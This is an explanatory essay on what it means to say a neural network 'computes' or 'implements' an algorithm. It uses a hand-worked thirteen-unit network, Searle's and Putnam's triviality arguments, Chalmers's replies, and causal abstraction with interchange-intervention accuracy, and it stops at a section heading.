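# What "computation" can mean when describing the internal processes of neural networks

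## What a network's structure is, and what researchers mean when they say it computes

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple units and the numerical connections between them. Engineers choose how to arrange the units, and a training process then gradually adjusts the connections until the network does well at some task. Nobody writes down the procedure by which the finished network gets from input to output. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out that procedure. Researchers in the field say that a network "computes" an intermediate quantity or "implements" an algorithm. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines the field as the study of networks' "inner computations" and their translation into algorithms that people can understand.

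The claim that a network computes something is harder to interpret than it looks. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued for decades over what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out a computation, and they have had only limited access to the systems in question. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) ask what would be left to explain if scientists could record and alter every neuron at will. Researchers can more or less do this with artificial networks, because they can read and change every connection strength and internal value. So a researcher who says that a network computes something is hardly reporting a part that nobody had noticed.

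### A network small enough to run by hand

Geiger and colleagues use an example network with thirteen units. It solves a task from animal psychology called hierarchical equality, in which a subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the relation in the first pair, same or different, is also the relation in the second. The answer is yes for two diamonds next to two smiling faces, because the objects in each pair are the same. It is also yes for a diamond and a square next to a smiling and a frowning face, because the objects in each pair differ. The answer is no for a diamond and a square next to two identical faces. Humans and chimpanzees can do this task, but pigeons have not succeeded at it. Some psychologists have argued that it requires something like symbolic thought, because the subject has to compare two comparisons.

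In the network's version, every object is a 0 or a 1. The network has an input layer of four units, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output unit. Each unit holds a number, called its activation, and connects to every unit in the next layer. Each connection has a fixed number, called its weight. A unit's activation is the sum of the activations in the previous layer, each multiplied by the weight on its connection, or zero if that sum is negative. Replacing negative sums with zero is called ReLU, for rectified linear unit: ReLU(n) = max(0, n). Without ReLU, the three layers of weights would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication, which cannot solve this task.

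The weights fit in three matrices. The number in row i and column j is the weight from unit i of one layer to unit j of the next.

```
         W1                     W2                W3

  1   -1    0    0       1   -1    1    0        1
 -1    1    0    0       1   -1    1    0        1
  0    0    1   -1      -1    1    0    1       -0.99
  0    0   -1    1      -1    1    0    1       -0.99
```

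A forward pass runs the network from input to output. For the input (1,1,0,1), the first pair matches and the second does not, so the right answer is "no". The four sums for the first hidden layer are 1−1 = 0, −1+1 = 0, 0−1 = −1 and 0+1 = 1, and ReLU turns these into (0,0,0,1). Only the fourth unit is above zero, so the sums for the second hidden layer are the fourth row of W2, (−1,1,0,1), which ReLU turns into (0,1,0,1). The output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. Geiger and colleagues read an output of zero or less as "same relation" and anything above zero as "no", so the network's answer is correct.

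For the other inputs, let p be |x₁ − x₂|, which is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it does not, and let q be |x₃ − x₄|. The output is then ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q)). If both pairs match, this is 0. If both differ, it is also 0, because ReLU turns −1.98 into 0. If only one pair matches, it is 0.01. Some versions of the paper print the last two output weights as 0.99, without the minus sign. With those weights, the input (1,0,1,0), in which both pairs differ, would give 1.98 and a wrong "no". *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula for a larger network of the same design, with a minus sign on both terms.

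The network is a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for each that gives its value from the values of others. It has thirteen variables and the rules above. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a chosen value and lets the rest of the system run as usual. If we hold the fourth unit of the first hidden layer at 0 during the run on (1,1,0,1), every later unit goes to 0 and the answer flips to "yes". Researchers often take the value from a run on a different input, which they call an interchange intervention or activation patching. For example, the third and fourth units of the first hidden layer are both 0 on the input (1,1,0,0), and copying those values into the run on (1,1,0,1) also flips the answer.

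A structural description of a network covers only its architecture, weights, activations, and the causal dependencies among its units. A computational description specifies a function the network computes, or an algorithm it carries out and the intermediate variables of that algorithm.

The same vocabulary applies to large language models. They are transformers, in which each layer reads from a running set of numbers, the residual stream, and adds to it. One part of each layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, multiplies, adds and applies a nonlinear function, much as the small network does. The other part, attention, moves information between positions in the text. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after any layer as the encoded input plus everything the attention and MLP blocks have added by then.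 This is also a structural description, and it is complete once someone fills in the billions of weights.

### Four things "it computes" can mean

Someone who says that the small network computes might mean only that it carries out the arithmetic of the forward pass. On the input (1,1,0,1), it multiplies, adds and sets negative values to zero to get 0.01. (Strictly, the computer running the network does the arithmetic, but the distinction doesn't matter here.) This claim restates the structural description, so anyone who has the matrices already knows it.

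The speaker may instead mean that the network computes a function, a pairing of inputs with outputs. This one pairs eight of the sixteen possible inputs with "yes" and eight with "no", and anyone can check them all. The function leaves out most of the network's structure. Deleting the last two units of the second hidden layer changes the output for a mismatch from 0.01 to 1 and leaves the output for a match at 0, so the network is different but all its answers are the same. The function also depends on a rule for reading the output, which the matrices don't contain. Nothing in the weights makes 0.01 a "no". Still, once people agree on how to read the inputs and outputs, there is little left to argue about. With a large model, they can test only a finite sample of inputs and so may be wrong about the function, but that is a lack of evidence, not a disagreement about what "computes" means.

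To say that the network implements an algorithm is to say more. An algorithm is a procedure with intermediate steps, and one can write it as a causal model in its own right. Geiger and colleagues propose a model with seven variables. Four stand for the objects. B₁ is 1 if the first two objects match and 0 if they do not, B₂ does the same for the second two, and C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ agree. Yet a quite different procedure gives the same sixteen answers: count the ones in the input, and answer "yes" if the count is even. For (1,1,0,1) the count is three, hence "no". This second procedure never compares the members of a pair, and its answers never depart from those of the first. No list of answers, then, can establish that the network compares each pair and then compares the results. Such a claim concerns what happens in between, and for it to be true a certain relation has to hold between network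 and algorithm. Philosophers call the relation implementation and disagree about what it is. (The test that Geiger and colleagues favour, and that the small network passes, asks whether interventions on the two have matching effects.)

Saying that a network computes can also mean that it processes information about something. In the version with faces, one would say that the third and fourth units of the first hidden layer together represent whether the two faces wear the same expression, because their values depend on whether the expressions match and the rest of the network uses those values to reach the answer. If the last two inputs were connected to two light switches instead, the same units would carry information about the switches, even though no weight had changed. Whether such a claim is true therefore depends on what the inputs stand for, which neither the weights nor the seven-variable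 algorithm specifies.

Interpretability claims are mostly about algorithms and information rather than matrix multiplication. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) says that one way to think about networks is that they "learn parameters that implement neural algorithms". One of its examples is a small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. The network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers using waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person might. Researchers recognised the method only in retrospect. Barez and colleagues give an example of another type of claim, that a certain MLP block retrieves factual knowledge about Paris. This claim describes both a step in a procedure, retrieval, and a subject matter, Paris. Many claims in the field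 combine the two, which makes it easy to mistake evidence for the step for evidence about the subject matter.

### Marr's levels and Olah's compiled program

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that fully understanding an information-processing system requires analysing it at three levels. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and why it solves that one. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedure it uses, and the implementation level concerns how physical parts carry out the procedure. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, recall Marr's example of a cash register. Shoppers expect the total to be the same whatever order the goods reach the till in, and expectations like this identify arithmetic as the right theory of what the machine is for. For the small network, the computational level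 is the task of judging whether two relations match. One proposal at the algorithmic level is that the network compares each pair and then compares the results. The matrices and ReLU belong to the implementation level.

Researchers can use analysis at the computational level to predict a network's behavior without examining its internals. Training rewards a language model for predicting likely text, so one might expect it to do worse when the correct answer is unlikely text, even in a task where likelihood should be irrelevant. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but 17% of the time when it was 29, a number that people write less often.

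Marr's terms are easy to misread. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess AI consciousness, points out that his computational level is the mapping from input to output, while the processing that turns input into output belongs to his algorithmic level. Interpretability researchers who say "computation" usually mean the algorithmic level.

Writers also disagree about which level the field's findings belong to. *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues, places mechanistic interpretability at the algorithmic level. Ku and colleagues list activation patching and the study of small groups of connected units under implementation, alongside single-cell recordings in neuroscience. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) places approaches to explaining a model's behaviour at both levels. The disagreement matters because a finding about which parts affect which describes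 one network's structure, whereas a finding about a procedure could also hold for a network built differently. Marr's scheme distinguishes these two kinds of finding but provides no test for which procedure a given set of parts carries out.

*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note by Olah from June 2022, compares mechanistic interpretability to reverse engineering a compiled program. Programmers name the variables in their source code, but a compiler turns that code into machine instructions, usually without the names. In the analogy, the network's weights are the compiled program, its architecture is the machine that runs it, and its activations are the contents of memory. A variable is a neuron or some combination of neurons. The statement y = x + 5 means little to a reader who does not know what x and y are, and a weight of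 −1 likewise means little until one knows what the units it connects are for. Olah thinks that finding this out is arguably the central task. He sees great value in it because nobody can list every input to a language model, and code describes a program's behaviour even on inputs that nobody has tried.

However, the analogy assumes that there is source code to recover. A reverse engineer can be right or wrong about which variables a programmer used because the compiled program once had source code, which a trained network never did. The thirteen-unit network is misleading here because its makers chose its weights to carry out the two-step procedure, which makes it tempting to let their intention settle what the network implements. When a network is trained, nobody chooses the weights to carry out a particular procedure. According to *Causal Abstraction*, looking at the weights of a network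 trained on the same task gives no insight into whether it implements the two-step algorithm.

### Features, circuits and algorithms

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) notes that the field does not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description. Many researchers instead adopt the working assumptions that a network's activations hold the values of internal variables, called features, that successive layers combine these features in structured circuits, and that the circuits together implement algorithms people can understand at least in part.

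Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of a layer's possible activations. Its activation must predict the presence of some concept and causally affect how that concept shows up in behaviour. The structure is often a direction, meaning a weighted sum of units. In the first hidden layer of the small network, the third unit is above zero only when the second pair is (1,0), and the fourth only when it is (0,1). Their sum tracks whether the two values in the pair differ, which neither unit does alone. In the next layer, the fourth unit alone holds exactly that quantity, so the same variable is a direction in one layer and a neuron in the next. Single neurons in large networks often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers have moved from studying neurons to studying directions.

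Researchers have no settled general definition of a feature, as Olah acknowledges. Defining features as properties of the input that people can put into words excludes features that people do not understand. If any function of the input counts, then "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car", which seems wrong to him. He prefers to say that features are the independent units into which a representation decomposes, though he concedes that this is fuzzier. The definition matters because an algorithm needs variables, and researchers who lack a principled way to pick them out of the activations cannot say in a principled way which algorithm the network runs.

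A circuit, again following Barez and colleagues, is a part of the network's graph of operations that contributes to some behaviour. Its nodes are components or features, and its edges are the flow of information between them. In the small network, the last two inputs, the two hidden units that respond to them, and the connections between these form a circuit for comparing the second pair. Some researchers look for the smallest set of components that reproduces a behaviour across a whole set of inputs, while others look for the path that leads to one particular output, and the results can be very different. On the input (1,1,0,1), the first two hidden units are zero, so a trace of the active units on that input alone would miss the comparison of the first pair.

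Simon and colleagues list further assumptions that often go unstated, including that features are linear directions, that features and circuits have a definite location in the network, and that complex computations are built from simpler ones. Barez and colleagues describe the field's core hypotheses as not yet rigorously proven, and they cite both support for and counterexamples to the hypothesis that features are linear. A researcher who moves from activations to features, then to circuits and finally to an algorithm may go wrong at any step, for reasons unrelated to philosophy.

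### The dilemma

Even if every step has gone well, there is a problem with reporting that the network compares the second pair. If computation is just structure, the word "computation" is redundant because the report adds nothing to the structural description, but if computation is something more, it seems not to be in the network.

The first half of the dilemma starts from the observation in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers, in an obvious sense, already know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model. The matrices fix the output for every input and the result of every intervention, so the report about the second pair predicts nothing that does not follow from them. The report is much easier to grasp, and the same paper stresses that explanations in terms of weights and vectors fail to give people understanding. But if that is its only advantage, "computes" is a convenience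 for human readers, and a patient enough reader could do without it. Whether computational descriptions have some advantage that patience cannot replace is a separate question.

The other half of the question is where the extra content would come from. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) states the common view that a network's architecture and learned parameters jointly determine the computation it implements. One might call this structure-immanent computation, because the structure fixes it without any contribution from an observer. Architecture and parameters certainly determine the activations. It is harder to see how they determine that two hidden units count as one variable, or that 0.01 counts as "no", let alone that the variable concerns faces. In the example, people made all of these choices. They may have chosen well, and there may be tests that separate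 good choices from what *Causal Abstraction* calls "just-so" stories, which have no tie to the model's internal workings. Some philosophers doubt that any test could remove the observer's role, because they think a system computes only relative to someone who describes it or uses it as computing.

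## The view that computation is assigned by an observer

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, the philosopher John Searle (1990) argued that nobody could discover a computation inside a physical system, because people assign computations to systems. He was criticising the idea that the brain is a computer, but his argument applies to any physical system. He began with Alan Turing's definition of a computing machine, which reads and writes 0s and 1s according to instructions. In a real computer, the 0s and 1s are voltages or other physical states that somebody has decided to treat as 0s and 1s. Almost anything can be treated this way, and Searle borrowed from another philosopher, Ned Block, the example of a logic gate made of cats, mice and cheese. A carburettor, by contrast, can't be made of just anything, because it has to produce a particular physical effect.

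If a system computes whenever someone can label its states with 0s and 1s, then everything computes. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle wrote that by this definition the wall behind his back is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same formal structure as the program. A big enough wall would be running every program. This is called a triviality argument, meaning an argument that under a proposed definition of implementation, nearly every system implements nearly every computation.

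Searle did not prove his claim about the wall, but Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, credits Jack Copeland with a proof that lets the program's memory registers occupy different parts of the wall at different times. Computer scientists work hard to find fast algorithms for problems such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Shagrir writes that if the triviality argument were right, a rock would already be running both the slow and the fast algorithms at the same time.

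### Putnam's construction

Hilary Putnam published a detailed proof of a similar claim in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. *What is a physical realization* (Giunti, 2017) quotes the claim as "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton". A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule that determines which state follows each one. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, such as a rock. Putnam assumed that no such system is ever in exactly the same total physical state twice, because outside radiation keeps changing it.

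An automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, runs A, B, A, B in four steps. A rock sits on a table for four minutes and is in a different physical state in each minute, p1, p2, p3 and then p4. If we define A as "p1 or p3" and B as "p2 or p4", the rock has also gone through A, B, A, B. Chalmers (1996) sets out the idea of implementation behind this example in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, a reply to Putnam. Under this idea, a system implements an automaton if some mapping pairs its physical states with the automaton's states so that the physical changes mirror the formal ones. The rock qualifies merely because its states differ. It would also implement an automaton that runs A, B, C and then stays in C, if we defined A as p1, B as p2 and C as "p3 or p4".

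The same construction works on the thirteen-unit network of Geiger and colleagues. On the input (1,1,0,1), its layers fill one after another.

| State | Layer just filled | Activations | Automaton state |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | input | (1,1,0,1) | A |
| p2 | first hidden | (0,0,0,1) | B |
| p3 | second hidden | (0,1,0,1) | A |
| p4 | output | 0.01 | B |

The network has now "implemented" an automaton that might describe a blinking light. If any mapping from activations to an algorithm's states were enough to show that a network implements the algorithm, almost any algorithm would pass the test. The construction requires distinct states, and an idealised network does not always have them. On the input (0,0,0,0), for example, every unit stays at 0 throughout. But Putnam's assumption is about physical objects, and if it is true, the chip running the network still passes through four different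 states.

### Inputs that the network never received

One reply is that the mapping covers only the states that occurred in the run. If the network receives (1,0,0,0) instead, its input layer and first hidden layer both hold (1,0,0,0), and neither state belongs to A or B. An automaton specifies what would follow each of its states, but Putnam's definitions don't extend to states outside the run.

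Chalmers develops this reply in two ways. First, he requires transitions to be reliable. If a gust of wind had hit the rock after the first minute, the rock might never have reached p2. Putnam had argued that p1 does determine p2, since a being who knew the laws of nature and all the outside influences could work out p2 from p1. Chalmers objects that these influences include those at work during the second minute, whereas p1 alone has to determine what comes next. Second, an automaton usually has states that it doesn't visit on a given run, and the system must have counterparts for those too. Putnam matched only a trace, the sequence of states on one run. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002), a rejoinder to Chalmers, defends only the weaker claim that every open system implements the trace of an automaton over a finite time. This weaker claim matters little for neural networks, because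 researchers attribute algorithms to networks partly to predict what the networks will do on new inputs.

However, Chalmers goes on to show that the reply fails if only a clock and a dial are added to the rock. The clock steps reliably through a series of states whatever happens around it, and the dial stays wherever someone sets it. In the state [i, j], the clock is at i and the dial is at j. Suppose an automaton alternates between A and B if it starts in either of them, and between C and D if it starts in either of those. With the dial at 1, the system passes through [1,1], [2,1], [3,1] and [4,1]. We can map the states with odd clock readings to A and those with even readings to B. With the dial at 2, we can map the odd readings to C and the even readings to D.

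Suppose the dial stays at 1 throughout the actual run. If the system had been in C, it would have gone to D, because the dial would have stayed at 2 while the clock moved on. All the required counterfactuals hold, provided the clock has infinitely many states, since otherwise its last state would have no successor. The proof works for every automaton without inputs, and the computer that runs a neural network contains many parts that can serve as clocks and dials.

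Chalmers takes this to show that automata without inputs are trivial, not that computation is. Such an automaton can only follow a fixed sequence of states that ends in a loop, whereas one with inputs can branch. For automata with inputs and outputs, Putnam claimed only that a system implements every automaton whose input-output behaviour it shares, not that a rock implements all of them. Chalmers proves a version of Putnam's claim that respects counterfactuals, for systems that have a dial and record all their inputs.

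Chalmers compares a machine that outputs zero whatever its input with one that tests whether its input is prime and then outputs zero anyway. If the first machine is given a dial and a record of its inputs, it implements the second, although it never tests whether a number is prime. In the same way, a device that received the four objects in Geiger and colleagues' task one at a time, kept a list of them and answered correctly would qualify both as comparing pairs and as counting ones. Chalmers finds this result counterintuitive and attributes it to the use of automata whose states have no parts. He replaces them with combinatorial state automata, whose states do have parts, and which rocks and walls do not implement except in very simple cases. However, a theorem from 2025 shows that the problem returns for neural networks.

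### The objection without the wall

None of this would have troubled Searle much. He did not consider it a serious problem that walls run WordStar, and he expected a better definition of computation, one that required enough causal structure to support counterfactuals, to rule it out. He thought the deeper problem was that a physical state is a computational state only relative to a role that somebody gives it. Applied to a neural network, his argument runs as follows:

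1. A computation consists of steps among abstract states or symbols.
2. A network's structure fixes only numerical or physical states and the causal relations among them.
3. A claim that the network carries out a computation therefore needs a mapping from the network's states to the abstract ones.
4. The mapping is not part of the structure.
5. So the computation is not part of the structure either.

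If the argument is sound, the idea that a system's computation is inherent in its structure is incoherent. Searle wrote that the claim that the brain is a digital computer "does not get up to the level of falsehood", because it has no clear sense. In The New York Review of Books, he said more cautiously that nobody had yet given the question a clear sense, but he did not rule out that someone could.

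The first premise is hard to deny, since the same algorithm can run on machines that have nothing physical in common. The word "symbol" is open to a minor objection. Preston points out in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence* that a symbol's shape seems physical enough, and that geese flew in V formations before there were people to see them. But the argument doesn't depend on symbols, because Searle made the same point about discrete states and the transitions between them.

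The second premise does not fit artificial networks well. Weights and activations are numbers, but a chip contains voltages, so a researcher who reads 0.01 off the output unit is relying on a mapping that someone has already applied. Searle noticed that cognitive scientists would admit that a circuit does not really multiply six by eight, yet insist that it really does manipulate 0s and 1s. He replied that anyone who admits the first must also admit that the circuit does not really manipulate 0s and 1s. By the same reasoning, anyone who denies that an algorithm is in the network because finding it requires a mapping must also deny that the weights and activations are in the chip. The objection therefore does not support the common position that the structural description is fact and only the algorithm is interpretation.

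As for the third premise, many objective claims need a mapping. Giving a table's length in metres requires a convention that pairs lengths with numbers, but the convention doesn't affect how long the table is.

The difficulty is in the step from the fourth premise to the conclusion. A mapping that somebody has written down is not part of the network. But under Chalmers's definition, a system implements an automaton if a suitable mapping exists, and whether one exists depends on how the system's states lead to one another, not on whether anyone has thought of the mapping. Similarly, whether a certain key would open a lock doesn't depend on whether anyone has cut that key. The conclusion therefore doesn't follow on this definition, and Chalmers accordingly calls implementation perfectly objective.

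Searle granted that people might find a pattern of events in his brain with the same form as a text editor running on his computer, but he denied that the pattern would be a computation until someone interpreted it as one. He called mass and molecules intrinsic features of the world because they would exist even if there had never been any observers. He compared computers to chairs instead. A natural object might be shaped like a chair, but it would not function as one unless somebody used it or regarded it that way.

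The disagreement is largely about whether the word "computation" applies to a pattern on its own or only to a pattern that someone interprets. An interpretability researcher who says that a network compares the second pair of objects usually means that the pattern exists and would persist under other inputs and interventions. Searle's argument does not count against that claim, though he would refuse to call the pattern a computation.

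Searle's reason for refusing is also open to question. Preston points out that a heart pumps blood whatever anyone thinks about it, although pumping is not a concept of physics, and that many chairs never get used. So a feature can fall outside physics without depending on an observer. White, in *Observer Relativity, Physical Properties and Computation*, also rejects Searle's inference to observer-relativity. He traces the argument to intensionality in explanatory language, which means roughly that whether an explanation works can depend on how it describes things.

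Even so, Preston thinks Searle was right that a computer's designers had to decide which voltages would count as 0 and which as 1, and that the opposite choice would have worked equally well. He calls this assignment-dependence and compares it to money. Whether a piece of paper is currency has an objective answer, but that answer depends on what a central bank did in the past. Engineers decided how a trained network's hardware encodes numbers and what its inputs and outputs stand for, but nobody assigned meanings to its hidden units. Preston holds that people who say natural systems compute are extending the concept, rather than finding more instances of what our machines do. His reasoning seems to apply equally to algorithms that researchers find in a trained network's hidden layers.

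### What "in the network" can mean

How serious the objection is depends on what someone means by saying that a computation is in a network. If they mean that the computation is identical with the network's structure, they are wrong. *Pondering computation in the real world*, an internet forum post by Adam Shai, describes two adding machines: an electrical circuit with switches and lights, and a device in which marbles roll past seesaws. Both add, but different equations govern their behaviour, so addition can't be identical with either set of equations.

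Someone may instead mean that the structure alone determines which computation is the right one. Shai's electrical circuit is a problem for this idea. It is a half adder, which adds two one-digit binary numbers. One light stands for the ones and comes on when exactly one switch is on, and the other stands for the twos and comes on when both are. If the user swaps the lights' labels, 0 + 1 gives 2 and 1 + 1 gives 1, though nothing in the circuit has changed. Shai suggests that a computation may therefore depend on both a system's dynamics and an observer. He also considers a version of the image-recognition network AlexNet with a single output that is near 1 for cats and near 0 for everything else, and asks whether anything inside the network makes 1 mean "cat".

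A commenter replied that an adder needs little or no observer, because it reliably turns the same inputs into the same outputs, and what the lights represent depends on how people use the result. The commenter contrasted this with someone who labels two atoms in a rock, and then a third atom at a later moment, so that the labels spell out the logical operation AND. In that case the AND comes entirely from the person's labeling. Shai liked the distinction between performing a computation and using one, but wanted a formal theory that would make it precise. The commenter also thought that interpretability tools could answer the question about AlexNet by finding internal features that respond to cats. Shai answered that researchers identify such features by comparing a network's activity with inputs they already know, which a brain thinking about cats in the dark cannot do.

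Each of them is right about a different kind of claim. Swapping the labels changes which sum the lights display, but one light still comes on when the switches differ and the other when both are on. Claims about how the outputs depend on the inputs don't need an observer in the same way as claims about what the outputs stand for. Claims of the second kind need something beyond the circuit, and some critics think that representation is itself observer-relative.

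The dependence of outputs on inputs does not single out one computation, as Chalmers and Searle agree. Most physical systems implement several automata, including a trivial one with a single state, and people choose among these descriptions according to their purposes. Chalmers says this makes computational descriptions observer-relative in a weak sense, but he thinks this is harmless because few systems implement any given complex automaton. Shagrir agrees, and adds that computation could be objective even if every object implemented some automaton, just as mass is objective although every object has it.

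A more modest claim is that a network's structure fixes which computations it carries out once people have settled what counts as an acceptable mapping. The objection does not refute this claim, which already allows that people set the standard. Shagrir describes several proposed standards. One requires the states to cause one another, another requires the right counterfactuals, and Copeland's rules out labels devised after the event. *A Perspective on Putnam's Realizability Theorem in the Context of Unconventional Computation* (2015) pursues the same idea in a field that looks for computers in unusual physical systems. Its goal is a method for identifying the automaton that a physical system "naturally" implements.

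The standard is hard to justify. Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would rule out artificial ones such as "p1 or p3". The thirteen-unit network supports his doubt. When the second pair differs, either the third or the fourth unit of the first hidden layer is active, which is just as much an either-or as Putnam's A. But the third and fourth units have identical outgoing weights, so for every input the rest of the network responds in the same way whichever of them is active. The states p1 and p3 have no common effect of this kind. A standard based on effects can therefore separate the two cases, while a ban on either-or states would exclude both.

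### What the observer cannot choose

Searle said it is often useful to describe systems as computing, even when they compute nothing intrinsically. One of his examples was a nail, which someone could describe as using the impact of the hammer and the density of the wood to calculate how far to travel into a board. He also acknowledged that people build certain physical systems because they suit computational use much better than others.

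In *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, Endicott interprets Searle as holding that people assign syntax to physical systems arbitrarily. But Searle wrote that assigning observer-relative features to things is not arbitrary, because a thing's intrinsic features make it more or less suited to them. A puddle, for example, can't serve as a chair because it won't support a person's weight.

The same is true of networks. If a researcher proposed that the third unit of the first hidden layer registers, on its own, whether the second pair differs, the input (1,1,0,1) would count against the proposal, because the second pair differs there and the unit is at 0.

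## The view that computation is causal organisation in the network

The claim about the third hidden unit could turn out to be false because it implied something about what the network does. Many philosophers and interpretability researchers base their account of computation on implications of this kind, holding that a system implements an algorithm when its parts affect one another as the algorithm's variables do. If so, a researcher who names the algorithm is describing causal relations that existed before anyone studied the network.

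### States with separate parts

Putnam could attach the label A to "p1 or p3" because A has no parts that the rock would have to match. In Chalmers's combinatorial state automata, by contrast, each state is a list of values. In the hierarchical equality task, the list might hold the result of each comparison and the final answer. According to Geiger and colleagues' summary of Chalmers's condition, a system implements such an automaton only if it divides into suitable parts and the causal relations among those parts have the same form as the automaton's rules.

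To implement the equality algorithm, a rock would now need separate regions for the first comparison, the second comparison and the answer. Changing the first region from "match" to "differ" while leaving the second alone would have to reverse the answer in the third. A rock is very unlikely to do this. Adding a clock and a dial doesn't help, because the condition requires a separate part for each item, and the dial is a single part even if its position encodes the whole list. The condition also quickly becomes harder to meet as items are added. Each extra two-valued item doubles the number of combinations that must lead to the right successor, so twenty items give over a million.

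The words "suitable" and "causal" still need explaining. For "causal", Geiger and colleagues rely on the interventionist account of causation, which Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, also apply to neural networks. On this account, X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of its values, while everything else stays the same. Finding information in a network is therefore not enough to show that the information plays a causal role. Researchers can train a separate classifier, called a probe, to read a property off the activations, but the network may not use that property. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but the word would play no part in anything the pond does.

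### Causal abstraction, step by step

Geiger and colleagues begin with two causal models, a detailed one, L, and a simpler one, H. Here L is the thirteen-unit network and H is the seven-variable algorithm. Neither model has loops, so each has exactly one outcome once its inputs are set. Run(L) is the outcome of L, meaning the full list of its values. An intervention i turns L into another model, L_i, which has its own outcome.

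Two maps connect the models. The first, τ, translates the network's values into the algorithm's, and the second, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. H is an exact transformation of L if the following holds for every intervention i that ω covers:

```
τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))
```

The left side is the result of intervening on the network, running it, and translating the outcome. The right side is the result of translating the intervention, making it in the algorithm, and running the algorithm. If the two sides are always equal, the two models match in what happens and in what would have happened under each of these interventions.

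A constructive abstraction is an exact transformation built by grouping units. Each variable of the algorithm gets its own group, no unit belongs to two groups, and some units may belong to none. A map then turns the activations in each group into a value of the corresponding variable. In the small network, the input units correspond to the four objects. The first two units of the first hidden layer correspond to B₁, which is 1 if their activations are equal, and the other two correspond to B₂ in the same way. The output unit corresponds to C, which is 1 if the output is zero or less. The units in the second hidden layer belong to no group.

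Geiger and colleagues prove in *Causal Abstraction* that every such grouping can be built from three operations: dropping variables, merging variables and merging values. In the small network, merging values means treating (1,0) and (0,1) as a single value, "differ". They connect this operation to a philosophical example about a bird trained to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, it is misleading to say that crimson caused the peck, since the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. Likewise, the network gives the same answer for (1,0) and (0,1), so "differ" describes the cause better.

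The test can be done by hand. On the base input (1,1,0,1), the first hidden layer is (0,0,0,1) and the answer is "no". On any source input whose first pair is (0,1), the first two hidden units are 0 and 1. Copying these two values into the base run changes the first hidden layer to (0,1,0,1). The second hidden layer is the sum of the second and fourth rows of W2, which is (0,0,1,1). The output is −0.99 − 0.99 = −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0, so the answer changes to "yes".

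The corresponding intervention in the algorithm sets B₁ to 0, meaning "different", and leaves the inputs unchanged. B₂ is already 0, so the two comparisons agree and C becomes 1, which also means "yes". Both routes through the formula end at B₁ = 0, B₂ = 0 and C = 1. The later layers depend only on whether each group of hidden units is all zeros or contains a 1, so there are four combinations to check. The output is 0 when the two groups agree and 0.01 when they don't, so the algorithm passes every time.

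Counting the ones fails the test. The inputs (0,0,0,0) and (1,1,0,0) contain different numbers of ones, but every hidden unit is 0 on both, so no group of hidden units can hold the count. The test therefore distinguishes two procedures that give the same answers.

Passing the test establishes that the network implements the algorithm within its normal range, but not in every state a researcher could force on it. For example, if someone forced the first two hidden units to (1,1), which no input ever produces, while the second pair matched, the equal values would count as a match under the rule for B₁. The algorithm's answer would then be "yes", but the network's output would be 0.02, a "no". Geiger and colleagues note that constructive abstraction concerns only interventions that stay within what happens on real inputs.

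### Scoring a partial match

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm exactly, so researchers measure how close they come. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network produces the output the algorithm predicts. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score on every variable indicates that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and the algorithm. If the base and source are always the same input, the interventions change nothing, and IIA is ordinary accuracy.

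A network that gets every answer right can still score badly under a particular grouping. For example, a researcher might propose that the small network stores B₂ in the fourth unit of its second hidden layer. A probe could read the second comparison from that unit without error, because the unit is 1 exactly when the second pair differs. The table shows what happens when an interchange intervention changes the second comparison, first at the units that do correspond to B₂ and then at the proposed unit.

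| First pair | Second pair, changed from → to | Algorithm's answer | Answer after patching units 3 and 4, first hidden layer | Answer after patching unit 4, second hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| match | match → differ | no | no | yes |
| match | differ → match | yes | yes | no |
| differ | match → differ | yes | yes | yes |
| differ | differ → match | no | no | yes |

Patching the single unit gives the predicted answer in only one of the four cases. Half of all base–source pairs leave the comparison unchanged and so count as successes automatically, which brings the IIA to 62.5%. The proposal fails because the fourth unit contains the information but doesn't have the causal role of B₂. The first two units of that layer already hold the result of comparing the comparisons with each other, and patching the fourth unit doesn't change them.

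The example also shows that an IIA well above zero may mean very little, because part of the score comes from interventions that change nothing. The size of that part depends on which inputs the researcher samples.

### Changing the variables

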